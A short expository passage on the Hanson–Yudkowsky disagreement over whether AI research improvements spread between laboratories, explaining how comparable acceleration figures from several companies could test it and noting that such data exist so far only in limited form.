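Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about whether improvements would spread easily between laboratories, and testing their views requires comparable figures on acceleration from several companies. If improvements spread as easily as Hanson expects, the leading laboratories should speed up at about the same time. One laboratory should pull steadily away from the rest if improvements stay with the laboratory that found them. METR has published an estimate of acceleration only for Anthropic, and OpenAI's success rates on research tasks can't be converted into a speed.
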